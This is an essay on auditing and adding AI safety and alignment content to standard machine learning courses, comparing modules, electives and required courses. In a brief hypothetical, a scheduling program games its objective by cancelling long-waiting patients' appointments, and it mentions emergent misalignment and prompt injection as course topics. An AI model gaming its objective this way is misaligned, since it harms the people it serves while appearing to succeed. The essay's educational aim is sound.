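# Adding AI Safety and Alignment Content to Standard Machine Learning Courses

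## What core machine learning courses are, and what adding safety to them means

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Universities teach it mostly in computer science departments, as a short sequence of courses, and many of the people who later build AI systems take at least one. These courses mainly teach students to make a system perform well, for example by labelling more images correctly or winning more games. A system can also go wrong because its goal was badly chosen, its inputs differ from the data it learned from, or a user intends harm. Departments that taught these problems at all have tended to leave them to electives, but over the past decade a number of teachers have tried to move them into the core courses.

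### The sequence of courses

A large department may offer five core machine learning courses. Introductory AI surveys methods for making machines solve problems. Stanford's *CS221* (2026) covers search, game playing, logic, probabilistic reasoning, some machine learning, and Markov decision processes, which model an agent making a series of choices whose outcomes are partly random. The machine learning course turns to statistics. Stanford's *CS229* (2026) lists supervised learning (from examples that come with the right answers), unsupervised learning (finding structure in data without answers) and the theory of when a model that fits old data will also fit new data. Deep learning narrows the subject to neural networks. UC Berkeley's catalogue entry (2026) ranges from backpropagation, the method for computing how each of a network's weights should change, to the transformer, the design behind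 today's language models. Reinforcement learning covers agents that learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Language processing has become largely a course on large language models, and Stanford's version takes five weeks to get from the history of the field to agents that use tools.

The courses are only loosely ordered. The instructor who developed the introductory course at the University of Washington Bothell meant it as a gateway to the later machine learning courses, according to *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026). San José State University's *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) admits majors in computer science, data science, software engineering and two mixed programmes with mathematics and linguistics. The later courses require probability, linear algebra and multivariable calculus, so they have fewer and more advanced students,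 many of them graduate students. In a comment on Stanford's language-processing page, one student credits introductory AI with teaching algorithms, machine learning with teaching the mathematics, and language processing with teaching how to write a model.

A core course is one that a degree requires or that most students in the field take. AI courses are core mainly in the second sense. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey by the Computing Research Association, a body of North American computing departments. Of the 56 departments that answered, 60 per cent required no AI course for their general computing degree, and only 34 per cent offered more than two distinct undergraduate courses in AI, machine learning and robotics that year. These were large departments, most of which awarded over 200 computing degrees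 a year, and another 93 did not reply. The five-course sequence is therefore fairly uncommon. Many departments have to fit everything into one introductory course and one machine learning course, and some computing graduates take neither.

### Safety, alignment and ethics as course content

AI safety is the study of how AI systems cause harm, through failure, misuse or pursuit of the wrong goal, and of how to prevent it. Researchers disagree about how much the term should cover. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits it to unintended harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue for a much broader definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. They concede that people in the field often use the term more narrowly, to mean catastrophic risks from future systems or a branch of safety engineering,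 and treat bias as a separate subject. Some policy-minded documents already lean towards the broader definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes AI-generated sexual abuse imagery and the effect of chatbots on mental health alongside the loss of human control over AI systems.

The broad definition of safety includes too much to be a good standard for judging a course, though it is very useful for setting research priorities. It counts a lecture on biased loan decisions as a safety lecture, so a student could attend several such lectures without ever encountering a badly specified objective.

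Alignment is narrower than safety and means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. An assistant that writes a convincing fraudulent email on request does what its user intends, but the email can still harm the person who receives it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues from an engineering perspective that researchers who speak of alignment confuse whether a system meets its requirements with whether it is safe. The paper even denies that alignment is part of safety. That seems too strong, since many of the failures that worry safety researchers begin with a system having the wrong goal, but the paper is right to warn against treating the words as synonyms.

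"Alignment" has a second sense in the classroom, which causes more trouble. Language models first learn to predict text (pretraining), and developers then train them further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Some courses call all of this later training "alignment". One of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model using those predictions as its reward. Stanford held a lecture on RLHF and related methods in January 2026, with a suggested reading on "aligning" models to follow instructions. The lecture on social impacts and risks came four weeks later. A student could have learned a good deal about how to align a model from the first lecture, but very little about what happens when the reward is wrong.

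AI ethics research concerns fairness, accountability, transparency and the effects of deployed systems on the people subject to them. It overlaps with safety more than the two communities' habits suggest. If a company trained a model to rank job applicants using ten years of its managers' decisions, a safety researcher would point out that the company wanted good employees but trained the model to agree with past managers. An ethicist examining the same harm would ask whom those managers turned away, why, and to whom a rejected applicant can now complain. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) similarly describes safety researchers as tending to trace failures to a misspecified objective, and ethics researchers as tending to trace them to social systems that encode and spread old inequities.

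Other cases involve only one of the two. Suppose a hospital tells a scheduling program to minimise the average waiting time of the patients it sees, and the program cancels the appointments of those who have waited longest. The program has gamed its objective, and this would be a failure even if the cancellations fell evenly on every group of patients. Or suppose a government uses face recognition to follow protesters. The objection here is ethical, since the system may do exactly what its designers intended, with equal accuracy on every face.

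Research papers rarely cover both subjects. Roytburg and Miller searched 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found terms from both traditions in 609, under a tenth. Their method was rough, since it relied on keyword lists they wrote by hand and a language model to remove irrelevant papers, and it measured research rather than teaching. Still, people tend to teach what they know, so lectures probably don't combine the two subjects much more often than papers do.

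Most studies of what students have learned count ethics, and a lecture on fairness satisfies them. Such a lecture may contain nothing on misspecified objectives or on robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs change or when somebody tampers with them. Stanford's *Syllabus* (2026) for CS230, the deep learning course, lists both kinds of lecture. The one for 13 October pairs adversarial robustness with generative models, and the one for 27 October covers interpretability, fairness and the governance of language models. An ethics count would treat a course with only the second lecture the same way. Neither lecture title contains the word "ethics" or "safety", so a search for those terms would miss both. Short course descriptions are no better a guide. University of Washington's *CSE 415* (2026) puts "ethics of AI" at the end of a list of key techniques, after search,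 neural networks and large language models, which shows little more than that the course includes the subject.

### Three ways of adding it

The simplest way to add safety is a module, a self-contained unit of one to a few class sessions, with or without an assignment, that a teacher places inside an existing course. In autumn 2025, Stanford's *CS221* (2025) had a new lecture called "AI & Society" in the ninth of its ten weeks, and the last of its eight homeworks was on the same theme. Judging by the title, this material was closer to ethics than to safety. A teacher can add a module like this without changing anything earlier in the course, except what is dropped to make room, which also makes it easy for the next teacher to remove. The spring 2026 schedule, under different instructors, lists neither the lecture nor the homework, although a closing session on the future of AI may have covered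 some of the same topics.

A thread leaves the list of topics mostly unchanged. The teacher adds the new material to existing lectures and assignments, where the relevant technique comes up. For example, besides the two lectures above, Stanford lists a CS230 programming assignment on "debiasing" word vectors. These are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Because they come from ordinary text, they also pick up its associations, so the names of some occupations lie nearer to "man" and others nearer to "woman". An engineer can estimate a direction in the space that corresponds to gender and subtract the part along that direction from the vector for a word such as "receptionist". Students practise projection, which belongs in the course anyway, and learn about a documented harm.

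Stanford's reinforcement learning course, CS234, combines a thread with a small module at the end. *Course Description & Logistics* (2026) lists RLHF in both a lecture and the assignments, and gives "Alignment, Impacts" as the topic of the last lecture before the poster session. A thread is hard to recognise from outside a course, because an assignment on RLHF may require students to find out how a learned reward fails, or only to get the training to run.

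The third way is to redefine the technical topic to include the question of harm. Examples are scarce. The clearest is about ethics and comes from *Teaching Probabilistic Machine Learning in the Liberal Arts* (2025), which borrows three "layers of bias" from the political scientist Laurel Eckhouse and colleagues. The top layer is the fairness of a model's predictions, the second is prejudice in its data, and the base is whether anyone should judge an individual by statistics about a group at all. The paper argues that existing teaching connects technical content well enough to the upper layers but tends to leave the base to non-technical courses on AI and society. Yet the mathematics of a probabilistic model starts at the base, with a choice about what to treat as a random draw and what it is drawn from. The course therefore takes up the ethical question along with the modelling.

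The corresponding change in safety would be to redefine the agent. Introductory courses usually present a machine that maximises a given objective. A teacher could instead present one that is uncertain of the objective and has to learn it from people. Either change takes the instructor far more work than adding a module, because the notation, the exercises and often the textbook have to change too. But a later instructor who is short of time can't cut the material without also cutting the topic it is part of.

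### Why core courses, and the main doubt

Official requirements largely leave departments to decide which course should cover this material. CS2023, the curriculum guideline of the Association for Computing Machinery and two partner societies, recommends teaching ethics across a computing degree. ABET, the main accreditor of such degrees in the United States, expects graduates to be able to make ethical judgements.

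The case for core courses is that they reach students who would never choose a safety elective, and those students will build most of the systems. Cowit and colleagues held roundtables with 202 people in AI education, most of them university teachers. Participants argued similarly that ethics should run through every course, and graduates reported that a single elective had left them unprepared for their jobs. The researchers chose participants for their commitment to AI education and used a language model to summarise the transcripts. They checked samples but say they cannot rule out invented content. The main doubt about using core courses is whether safety would be taught well. Some of the same teachers said that neither they nor their colleagues had any training in how to teach ethics, and there is no obvious reason to expect better for safety. An instructor who has never worked on misspecified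 rewards may give only one lecture of news stories near the end of term, and students could reasonably conclude that the subject is an afterthought. Specialists are also hard to find. In the 2024 survey, 95 per cent of departments named a lack of people to teach AI of any kind as the top obstacle to offering more of it.

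## How to find out what a curriculum already covers

A department that wants to add safety to its core courses should first find out how much of it students already get. Few instructors know in detail what their colleagues teach, so asking around won't settle this. Researchers answer the same question for many universities with a syllabus study, in which they collect published course descriptions, schedules and reading lists and count the topics in them. Nearly all of these studies have counted ethics topics. The method also works for safety if the categories are changed, and two people could probably apply it to one department's core courses in a week or two.

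### Choosing courses and collecting documents

The choice of courses largely determines what the final percentage means. Saltz, Skirpan and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating Ethics within Machine-Learning Courses*, looked at the AI, machine learning and data science courses at the top 20 American computer science programmes in the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking. Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025), in *AI Ethics Education in India*, started from the top 100 engineering institutions in India's national ranking and collected whole computing curricula, including courses outside AI.

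Some courses are too new or too scattered to find through catalogues. In *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis*, Geng, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for courses on programming with AI tools by running fixed Google queries for three weeks in March 2026. They kept only advanced undergraduate courses that carried credit at an American university, which left 32, then checked those against three written criteria, which left 23. Their subject has little to do with safety, but they describe the procedure in enough detail for someone else to copy. The written criteria are especially worth copying, because a researcher who decides case by case will be tempted to keep whichever courses look interesting.

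A department should start with its own course list and select every course that a computing degree requires, plus the AI courses that most students choose. It should record each course's enrolment, since one safety lecture in a course of 400 reaches more people than a whole elective of 20. In *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*, Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026) also started with their own institution, using three coordinated courses from an AI degree. They then added courses from public registries and wrote to instructors whose syllabi were not online. This gave them a set of 16 courses, six of which they have so far mapped in depth.

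A catalogue entry may be a few lines long, while a good course website has a weekly schedule with slides. *The Ethical Skills We Are Not Teaching* (2022) examined 503 course descriptions and syllabi and judged the learning outcomes poorly described in 84.69 per cent of the courses. A department should therefore try to collect the same documents for each course (catalogue entry, syllabus, weekly schedule, reading list and assignments) and record what is missing, so that nobody later assumes a topic wasn't taught when only the schedule is missing. It should also collect documents from at least two successive offerings. A single-term audit of Stanford's CS221 would have given the wrong impression, since its lecture on AI and society was gone by the next spring.

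Software can collect some of this information, but people need to check the results. In *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.*, Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) used search tools and a language model to find the web pages of computing departments at several hundred universities. About a third of the links the tools first found were wrong, and people had to correct them.

### Coding the topics

Researchers then "code" the documents by assigning each item, such as a lecture title, to a category. Garrett, Beard and Fiesler did this for 51 courses in *More Than "If Time Allows"* (2020). Two of them first read the material and noted categories as they came up. They grouped these into a codebook, a list of categories that everyone applies in the same way, and then went through the whole set again. When a topic name was vague, they looked at the readings, slides or notes, and they discussed disagreements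 until they reached a consensus.

Small choices in the codebook can determine whether an audit finds safety content. *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education* (Hooper, 2026) includes the full codebook for a study of 24 AI ethics syllabi. The codebook's category for social implications includes algorithmic bias in hiring and excludes technical discussion of a model's accuracy that makes no reference to people. That rule is sensible for an ethics study, but in a safety audit it would exclude a lecture on why an image classifier trained on sunny roads fails in snow, which is the kind of lecture the audit is meant to find.

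A codebook for safety could start from these five categories, and a department would revise them after the first few courses.

| What counts | Lecture titles that may hide it | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objectives: a system scores well on its stated goal and defeats the purpose | Reward design, loss functions, choosing a metric | Optimising a goal that the course takes as given |
| Robustness: somebody alters the inputs on purpose, or the data in use differ from the training data | Regularisation, data augmentation, domain adaptation | Error on test data of the same kind as the training data |
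| Learning goals from people: how a reward learned from human judgements can mislead | RLHF, preference tuning, post-training | Getting the training to run |
| Oversight: how people notice and stop bad behaviour in a working system | Interpretability, evaluation, monitoring | Comparing models by accuracy alone |
| Misuse: what a user who intends harm could do, and how developers prevent it | Security, prompting, deployment | The course's own rules on using chatbots |

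Fairness, privacy and the other ethics topics need categories of their own, so that the department can report ethics and safety separately. For each item, the coders should also note the week, the number of sessions and whether any graded work depends on it. A useful question from Zare and colleagues is whether the course connects a harm to a particular choice of data, model or design. They found that courses with strong social critique often did not explain the mechanism behind the harm.

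Two people may code the same lecture title differently, so studies check how often coders agree. In the study by Geng and colleagues, three of the researchers coded the first 93 of 211 topic entries over three rounds, comparing answers and revising the definitions after each round. Once their agreement reached 0.80 on a scale called Fleiss' kappa, they divided the remaining 118 entries among themselves.

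Kappa corrects for the agreement that coders would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters a lot for a rare topic like safety. Suppose two coders read 100 lecture titles and each marks five as safety, but they pick entirely different ones. Their raw agreement is still 90 per cent, because both left the other 90 titles unmarked. Two people who each marked five titles at random would agree on 90.5 per cent of titles on average (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

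By this standard, some published checks are weak. In Hooper's study, one researcher coded everything and a second scholar reviewed the decisions, with raw agreement of at least 70 per cent. A reviewer who can see the first coder's answers is also more likely to agree with them than someone coding independently. A department with a dozen courses can do better with little extra work by having two people code every course separately and then settle each disagreement.

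Automatic coding can miss brief coverage of a subject. Javed, Nasir and colleagues, in *Get Out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education* (2023), applied topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together, to 166 AI ethics syllabi from 105 universities. Five of the ten resulting topics were about course administration, and the rest were media and society, philosophy, responsibility, data security and applications. Because the method looks for the most common patterns, it is unlikely to pick out one lecture on reward functions. Language models are more promising. For *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025), researchers told a model to act as a department chair and score each syllabus from 0 to 3 against a rubric, then verified the counts by hand. A department could use a model to flag lectures for closer reading, provided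 that somebody also reads a sample of those it didn't flag.

### What researchers have counted so far

Saltz and colleagues looked at 186 courses and found an ethics-related topic, such as privacy, fairness or bias, in 36 of them (19 per cent). The 36 included courses wholly about ethics. Only 12 per cent of the technical courses mentioned such a topic. The two figures are consistent if about 16 of the 36 were ethics courses, which would leave about 20 out of 170 technical ones. The researchers counted doubtful cases as ethics, which tends to raise the 12 per cent figure. But they may also have missed some topics, because they worked from course descriptions and used syllabi only when they could get them, according to *AI Ethics for All*, a set of slides by Fiesler, one of the researchers.

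Garrett and colleagues looked more closely at the AI and machine learning courses from that study and added others from a public list of syllabi contributed by instructors. This gave them 31 stand-alone AI ethics courses from 22 American universities and 20 technical courses from 12. Bias appeared in 87 per cent of the stand-alone courses. The category "future of AI", which included both superintelligence and the future of jobs, appeared in 26 per cent, or about eight courses. The technical courses covered a narrower range of topics, mostly bias, fairness and privacy.

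The more telling result was that most of the 20 technical courses that included ethics left it to the last two classes. One mentioned it on the first day, and another gave it no date and listed it as a discussion topic "if time allows". Courses that have fallen behind drop material at the end of term, so some of these sessions may never have taken place.

*How AI Ethics is Taught* (Aljedaani and Parthasarathy, 2026), a more recent and larger American count, analysed 955 AI-related syllabi from top universities. Only 83 of these, or 8.7 per cent, had any AI ethics content, and most of the 83 gave it one or two sessions. The 83 include dedicated ethics courses, so the closer comparison is with the earlier 19 per cent, not the 12 per cent of 2019. The lower share doesn't show whether ethics teaching has grown or shrunk, because the two teams chose different universities and probably defined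 "AI-related" and "ethics" differently.

Mittal and colleagues found AI ethics in 75 of 3,395 Indian syllabi, or 2.2 per cent, at 22 universities. Of those 75 courses, 60 per cent spent one session on the subject, 20 per cent spent two, about 13 per cent spent three to five, and 7 per cent were entirely about AI ethics. More than nine in ten of the syllabi listed only the standard textbooks and no reading on ethics.

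Other researchers count degree requirements instead of lectures. Muzny and colleagues found that 37.9 per cent of 66 American AI majors required a course on AI ethics, as did 24.1 per cent of 87 AI minors. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) cites a review of 250 programmes, 33 per cent of which required a stand-alone course on computing ethics. That review deliberately excluded ethics taught inside technical courses. These figures show how many degrees require students to study ethics somewhere, which a department should also know about its own degrees, but they don't measure what the machine learning course covers.

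### How much of this is safety

Nobody appears to have published a count in 2025 or 2026 of how many core AI courses teach safety or alignment. The closest figure is in the Indian study's table of topics, where Mittal and colleagues found "AI safety and robustness" in 16 per cent of the 75 courses. They included reliability, resistance to adversarial inputs, secure behaviour and safe reinforcement learning in that category.

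Sixteen per cent of 75 courses is 12, or 0.35 per cent of all 3,395 syllabi. Alignment is harder to count separately because the researchers put "value misalignment" in a different category, together with misinformation and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a language model reads). They found that category in eight courses. If no course falls into both categories, 20 courses touched on one or the other, which is still under 0.6 per cent of the syllabi.

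The Indian figure of 0.35 per cent and the American figure of 8.7 per cent do not show that Indian students are missing out. The first is for safety and the second for ethics, and the two have different denominators. The Indian researchers divided by all computing courses, most of which have no obvious reason to discuss AI, while the American researchers divided by AI-related courses only. For the same reason, the two ethics figures, 2.2 and 8.7 per cent, are not comparable. If a quarter of the 3,395 Indian courses were AI-related, and all 75 with ethics content were among them, the Indian share would be 75 out of about 849, or 8.8 per cent, almost the same as the American one. If only a tenth were AI-related, the Indian share would be 22 per cent, far above the American one. Without a separate count of AI-related courses, we cannot tell which country has the higher share. A department can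 avoid the problem by reporting plain counts, such as "two of our seven core AI courses", and naming the courses.

In Hooper's figures, nine of the 285 topic codes across the 24 ethics syllabi (about 3 per cent) fell in a category for hypothetical futures, such as machines with general human-level intelligence. Speculative topics may therefore be a small part of even dedicated ethics courses. The category excludes present-day failures, so it is a poor measure of safety teaching as a whole.

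### Where the method goes wrong

Researchers can only count courses they can find information about. Garrett and colleagues warn that their sample of stand-alone courses probably over-represents instructors who are active on social media and comfortable sharing their materials. In India, fewer than half of the 100 institutions had public course information. Instructors who publish a detailed syllabus probably take more care over their courses than those who don't, so I expect the published percentages to be somewhat too high.

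Omissions have the opposite effect, and they may be large. All 23 courses that Geng and colleagues studied required students to use generative AI for graded work, but only nine named a particular AI tool in their public materials. A count of tools based on those materials would have missed the other 14 courses. A count of safety lectures need not be this far off, because a schedule is more likely to include a lecture topic than the name of a program. Still, an instructor who spends twenty minutes of an optimisation lecture on badly chosen objectives has no particular reason to write it down.

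A keyword search finds some topics more easily than others. Fairness is usually listed by name, but robustness is often taught as an ordinary technique. A deep learning course may teach students to train a classifier on deliberately altered images, and the schedule may say only "regularisation". For courses that never mentioned AI ethics, Mittal and colleagues read the learning outcomes and looked for related themes, including safety and security. This method would still miss the regularisation lecture, so their count of 12 courses probably understates how much robustness is taught. A search for "alignment" returns too many results, because the word has a second meaning in the classroom.

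The regularisation lecture may not count as safety content. If students learn to raise the accuracy figure but never hear who might alter an image or why, they have learned a method that safety engineers use but not much about safety. It is probably best to record such lectures under a separate label, "technique only". They are also the easiest places to add safety content, because they already cover the mathematics.

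A department can ask its instructors what they teach, which is a large advantage over the researchers. Once the coding is done, the coders should send each instructor the page for their own course and ask what is wrong or missing. The request should cover only what they taught last time, because asking whether they like the idea of teaching safety will colour their answers. The coders should also ask for the exam papers and assignments. None of the 75 Indian syllabi described an assessment specifically on AI ethics. Some of those courses may well have had a question on it in the final exam, but an outsider can't tell from the syllabus.

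## Choosing between modules in core courses and a separate course

Once a department knows what its core courses leave out, it can cover that material by adding modules to those courses, offering an elective, requiring a separate course, or combining modules with an elective. A module usually reaches more students, but a separate course teaches each student far more. The choice depends mostly on whether the department wants every graduate to recognise a badly chosen objective or some graduates to be able to do research on the problem.

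Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, has taught AI safety both ways. In *Thoughts on AI safety* (2023), he describes a three-hour lecture in his deep learning course. By autumn 2025, he was teaching a separate course with thirteen sessions.

### Counting student-hours

A rough way to compare the designs is to multiply the number of students by the class hours each spends on safety. All the figures in this table are calculated for an assumed machine learning course with 300 students and two 75-minute sessions on safety, and an assumed 35-hour elective with 40 students.

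| Design | Students | Class hours each | Student-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module in a core course | 300 | 2.5 | 750 |
| Elective | 40 | 35 | 1,400 |
| Required separate course | 300 | 35 | 10,500 |
| Module and elective | 300, of whom 40 take both | 2.5 or 37.5 | 2,150 |

The elective provides almost twice as many student-hours as the module, although it reaches fewer than one in seven of the students. The module would need nearly four sessions to provide as many student-hours.

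These totals overstate what the elective adds, because some of its students would have learned the material anyway. If half of the 40 would have read the same papers on their own, the elective adds only 20 × 35 = 700 student-hours, slightly fewer than the module. The module's total would also drop, to 500, if the sessions fell in the last week of term and a third of the class stayed away.

The required course provides by far the most student-hours, but the department has to fit 35 hours into each of 300 students' timetables, which usually means dropping another course. Counting student-hours also equates one hour for each of ten students with ten hours for one student, which is often wrong for teaching. In two and a half hours, a student can learn that training a video site's recommender on clicks may not lead to satisfied viewers, but learning to design an experiment that detects the problem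 takes much longer.

### Three electives

*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a graduate elective at Shibaura Institute of Technology in Tokyo. In 2024 it had 35 students, including exchange students, and met weekly for 3.5 hours over seven weeks. The students did no coding. A typical session had about 100 minutes of lectures or invited talks, then an hour of work in fixed groups, then half an hour for the groups to present and question one another. For the midterm, each team chose a failure, such as a misspecified reward, and proposed a test for it and one or two remedies.

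The first two weeks of this elective, seven of its 24.5 hours, covered machine learning itself, including overfitting and gradient descent, because the students came from mixed backgrounds. A module in a machine learning course could skip this material, which its students already know, so an hour of the module may be worth somewhat more than an hour of the elective.

Nineteen of the 35 students answered the university's survey at the end of the course. On a single item covering both ethics and safety, 16 of them said they had at least somewhat achieved the aim of reasoning about these issues in deployed systems. Tan and colleagues conclude that the design is effective, but the survey supports only the weaker claim that most of those who replied felt they had learned something. It did not test what they knew before or after the course.

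Stanford's undergraduate course CS120 has more time, with 19 class meetings in autumn 2024 (Stanford, 2024). It starts with a definition of safe AI and an optional recap of machine learning. Three consecutive meetings then cover reward functions, human preferences and the alignment of language models. Later meetings cover adversarial attacks, methods for looking inside a model, and how people could supervise very capable systems. Students take weekly quizzes on the lectures and readings, and a final project counts for a third of the grade. The project can involve experiments, a literature review or policy recommendations, so that students without much technical background can take part.

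A teacher with one class period has to be much more selective. Freire's *Long-term Safety, Alignment, and Future of AI*, the 24th lecture of an introductory course at Emory University, covers near-term and long-term concerns, concrete safety problems and the alignment problem. Students can learn what the main terms mean from such a lecture, but they have no time to use them.

Barak's Harvard course, CS 2881R, is the most demanding of the three electives. According to the course page, Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), students should be familiar with proofs and probability, have taken an undergraduate machine learning course and be able to train a basic neural network. The page lists thirteen sessions of two hours and 45 minutes, or just under 36 hours in all. Students reproduced a published safety result for a midterm assignment and then wrote a five-to-ten-page research paper. Some extended a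 known result, while others started open-ended projects, such as a method for identifying the model behind an interface by sending it a few queries.

Barak wrote in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) that he capped enrolment to keep discussion workable and because computing capacity was limited, and he had to turn people away. Applicants had to submit a "homework zero", in which they reproduced a version of a result called emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. According to the head teaching assistant's account, *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, 274 people filled in an interest form, and the staff chose among applicants based on homework, interest and background.

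Harvard's official evaluation (2025) counts 65 students in the course, about a quarter of the number who had expressed interest. The course provided about 2,300 student-hours. Barak's three-hour lecture in 2023 would have needed an audience of about 775 to provide as many.

Thirty-five students gave the course an average overall rating of 4.43 out of 5, against a department mean of 3.99. Students rated the feedback on their work lower (3.59, slightly below the department's 3.68), and several complained that the staff announced the projects too late. A few wanted more technical lectures or problem sets. Students had to complete a substantial assignment to get into the course, so these ratings are weak evidence of how a compulsory class would react.

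### A required course

The University of Amsterdam requires every student in its AI master's programme, about 150 a year, to take a separate course on fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency (FACT-AI). It is mainly an ethics course. Its work on transparency overlaps with safety, since people need to understand a system to notice when it is going wrong, but misspecified objectives are not a main topic. *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (Lucic, Bleeker et al., 2021) describes the course's first two years.

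Students take it full-time for four weeks, after courses in computer vision, machine learning, language processing and deep learning. Each group chooses one of 10 to 15 recent papers, reimplements its algorithm, reruns the experiments and reports whether the original claims hold. If the code is already public, the group has to extend the method. If full-time means 40 hours a week, 150 students work about 24,000 hours in total. Most of those hours are outside class, so the total can't be compared with the class hours in the table.

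The results were good for a taught course. In the second year, 30 of the 32 groups submitted their reports to an international reproducibility competition, encouraged by a 5 per cent bonus on their grade. The competition accepted 23 reports in total, nine of them from the course. Those nine acceptances are stronger evidence than a satisfaction survey because outside reviewers judged the work, although they judged research skill rather than students' understanding of harm.

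In the course's first year, 79 of 149 students completed a survey. Of these, 67.8 per cent were satisfied or very satisfied with the course as a whole. Over 90 per cent were satisfied with the level of the report, but only 30.6 per cent were satisfied with the lectures. Lucic and colleagues suggest that the low score is due to the lectures being few and high-level. A module often consists of a high-level lecture, so a teacher with two sessions would probably do better to spend one on an exercise.

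The design takes a lot of teaching assistants' time. In the course's second year, they met each of the 32 groups for half an hour twice a week. That came to 32 hours of meetings a week, in addition to reading the papers beforehand and commenting on drafts. The course is also one of ten in the first year of the degree. A specialised master's programme can give a tenth of a year to this subject much more easily than a general computing degree that may not require any AI course.

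### Who can teach it and keep it current

A separate course needs one person who knows the subject, and that person can invite others. Six of the Stanford course's 19 meetings had guest speakers. Barak's guests in 2025 included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. He says in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that he tried to make each lecture follow from what students had already seen, to avoid a series of "canned talks". Few teachers have his contacts, but the head teaching assistant thinks a similar course could work well with less famous guests.

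With modules, more instructors have to teach safety, including some who may never have worked on it. If five core courses each have a module, five instructors have to be able to answer questions about it, unless a specialist visits each class. Lucic and colleagues give the shortage of qualified staff as one reason why departments find it hard to teach ethics in every course, but they chose a separate course because they were adding to an existing programme.

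Depending on one specialist also has a drawback. Barak also works at OpenAI, which the course page discloses as a potential conflict of interest. One student wrote in the evaluation that the course's main problem was treating current industry work as gospel, and asked for much more argument in class. This was a minority view, and others praised the range of perspectives. But when a course has a single organiser, students who disagree with his choice of topics have no second course to compare it with. Modules by several instructors would probably be more varied, though also more uneven in quality.

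A department without a specialist may be able to use a shared course. The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), a graduate course in Toronto, is free to students from the institute's sponsoring and affiliated universities and has room for 60 people. Sharing a course works well for an elective, but not for reaching hundreds of students in a core course.

Separate courses are easier to update, because the instructor can replace a week without disturbing the rest of a standard syllabus. Barak (2026) has already changed the order and many of the speakers for this autumn's edition. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, spoke about attacks on models in 2025 and about models' hacking abilities in 2026. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, moved from the sixth week to the fourth. One student in the 2025 course noted that some readings had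 come out the same week, and another complained that the staff assigned readings late, which is hard to avoid when the material is so recent.

A module has fewer slides to update than a separate course, and a short module on misspecified objectives may need little revision for years because the basic argument does not depend on the latest model. The bigger risk is that a new instructor drops the module, as happened to Stanford's lecture on AI and society. A separate course can disappear just as easily if its teacher leaves, but students and colleagues are more likely to notice.

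### What students learn about the status of the subject

The strongest argument for modules is that they present safety as part of ordinary engineering. Students infer how important a topic is from where it appears in the curriculum. If a student has to choose a reward function in a reinforcement learning assignment and also find a way for the agent to exploit it, the second task looks like part of the job. If all the safety material is in an elective, a student may reasonably conclude that only specialists need it.

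But modules can easily become token, like many of the end-of-term ethics sessions that Garrett and colleagues found. A final-week lecture with no graded work may hurt the subject's standing more than having no lecture at all, because it teaches students to see safety as material they can skip when studying for the exam. Even a short module should therefore include a graded question.

A required course avoids suggesting that safety is optional, but students may resent it. At Amsterdam, students had asked for the course, which probably helped. Lucic and colleagues still worried that a technical class would see it as a "distraction from the real material", so they built it around programming. They also conceded that it needed more non-technical perspectives. A compulsory safety course would involve the same trade-off, though perhaps a milder one, since much of safety is technical.

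Electives, by contrast, tend to attract students who are already interested. In their notes on the first Harvard lecture, Chooi, Siwek and Wang write that one of them had spent part of the summer reading a popular book on alignment. The head teaching assistant reports that for some students the course confirmed existing interests instead of changing them. Still, this self-selection was far from complete. In the official evaluation, 14 students gave a degree requirement among their reasons for enrolling, compared with 22 who ticked "elective". One student who was not especially worried about AI risk highly recommended the course, but said it had not changed their research interests.

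Who takes a course also affects how a teacher can run it. The Harvard course's head teaching assistant doubts that it would have gone as well with undergraduates, because the staff played down grades and relied on students to take loosely specified projects seriously. Amsterdam's compulsory course had more structure, with an approved list of papers, draft reports halfway through and frequent meetings. A department that makes a successful elective compulsory will probably need to redesign it.

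### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of modules and separate courses for safety content. The evaluations from Shibaura, Harvard and Amsterdam each cover one course in one format, without a comparison group, and the Amsterdam evaluation is about ethics. Their ratings aren't comparable because the students, questions and response rates all differ. Syllabus studies count what courses offer but don't measure what students learn.

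Comparing average test scores directly would also mislead, because students who choose an elective would probably score higher than the rest of their year even if it taught them nothing. If more applicants pass the entry homework than there are places, the department can choose among them by lottery and, a term later, test both those who got a place and those who didn't. The test could include a reward function, with students explaining how a system could score well on it without doing the intended task. The difference between the two groups' scores would measure what the elective had added, at least for students who wanted to take it.

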